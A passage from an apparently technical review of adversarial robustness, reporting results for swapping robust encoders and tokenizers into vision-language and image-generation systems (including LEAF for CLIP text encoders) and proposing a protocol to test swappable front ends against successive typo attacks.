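They plugged one of these encoders into a system that answers questions about pictures using the language model LLaMA-2-7B, and left everything else unchanged. The attack could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Average accuracy under attack rose from 10.0 to 45.2 percent, while accuracy without an attack fell from 66.9 to 62.5 percent. The attack targeted the whole system, including the new encoder, which is a harder test than most text defences have faced.

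In another experiment, Bhagwatkar and colleagues adversarially trained an encoder, its code list and a classifier together on a single task, classifying pictures from Imagenette, a small set of labelled photographs. They then put the resulting tokenizer into FuseLIP, a system that matches pictures with text. The table gives FuseLIP's accuracy in percent on two search tasks, first with clean pictures and then with attacked ones.

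| Tokenizer in FuseLIP | OI-Pos | OI-Crop |
|---|---|---|
| original | 69.2 / 5.4 | 71.8 / 7.4 |
| trained together with a classifier | 31.8 / 21.6 | 15.2 / 9.6 |
| encoder trained alone to imitate the original | 58.0 / 48.0 | 60.4 / 42.2 |

The jointly trained version did best on Imagenette itself, with 79.4 percent accuracy under attack compared with 64.4 for the imitation. But its vectors had drifted away from those FuseLIP was trained on. The same drift could affect the word vectors of ASCC-defense and FTML.

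The closest example with text is LEAF, from *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025). Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a text encoder from CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a shared vector space. LEAF retrains this encoder with the objective above, using misspelled captions in place of altered pictures. The encoder is a whole transformer, so the replacement is much larger than a tokenizer and embedding table.

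Searching for the most harmful misspelling at every training step would be slow, so LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions in the caption, keeps the position where it does the most harm, and then tries 50 random characters there. Preparing 128 captions takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of Charmer. Training uses 80,000 captions, repeated 30 times, on one A100 graphics card.

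With the new encoders in SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, the pictures matched clean captions almost as well as before, scoring 31.80 instead of 31.90. When an attacker changed two characters to disturb the encoders' output as much as possible, the score was 27.14, compared with 24.65 for the original encoders. The swap avoids about a third of the damage. SDXL uses two text encoders of different sizes, and each needed its own robust version, as one would expect if vectors fit only one model. But the smaller robust encoder also works in an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, because both generators were built around the same CLIP encoder.

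LEAF also shows that replacing an encoder can lower accuracy on inputs that nobody attacked. CLIP can classify photographs by comparing them with short captions. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed every kind of character change in training, accuracy on clean photographs from ImageNet fell from 74.7 to 65.5 percent. One likely reason is that changing a single letter can turn "bear" into "beer", so the encoder learned to treat different words as equivalent. When they forbade changes that create new English words, accuracy fell only to 72.6 percent. The restriction also lowered accuracy on news articles with one changed character from 66.3 to 63.2 percent, still far above the original encoder's 44.5.

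### How to test a swap

A proper test of MockingBERT's claim would use several trained classifiers for different tasks and keep their weights fixed. Attacks would arrive one at a time, for example inner-letter typos, then split and joined words, lookalike symbols, changes to first letters, and phonetic spellings. In each round, the defenders would get a sample of the new attack and a set amount of computing time to train a new front end, which they would then use with every classifier.

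After every swap, the testers would measure clean accuracy and accuracy under all the attacks so far. They would have to run each attack afresh against the new front end instead of reusing stored texts. Let $A_{t,j}$ be the accuracy under attack $j$ after round $t$. The gain from a swap and the average loss on older attacks are then

$$G_t=A_{t,t}-A_{t-1,t},\qquad F_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j<t}\left(A_{j,j}-A_{t,j}\right)$$

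If we treat the two MockingBERT modules on IMDb as the first two rounds, the gain is 8.8 points and the loss is 3.8. Over five rounds, losses of that size could add up, or they could disappear if each new module trained on examples of all earlier attacks. Comparing modules trained with and without those earlier examples would be one of the most useful parts of the experiment. The comparison would need more than 500 texts per measurement. Reliably detecting a loss of 2 points takes about 8,000 texts if the samples are independent, but fewer if every front end is tested on the same texts.

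The experiment would also need to compare the shared module with other defences. A second team could spend the same computing time on adversarial training of the classifiers, and a third could retrain a text rewriter. The number of classifiers and the time from the first sample of an attack to a tested replacement would matter, because the second team has to retrain every classifier in each round, while a shared module has to be trained only once.
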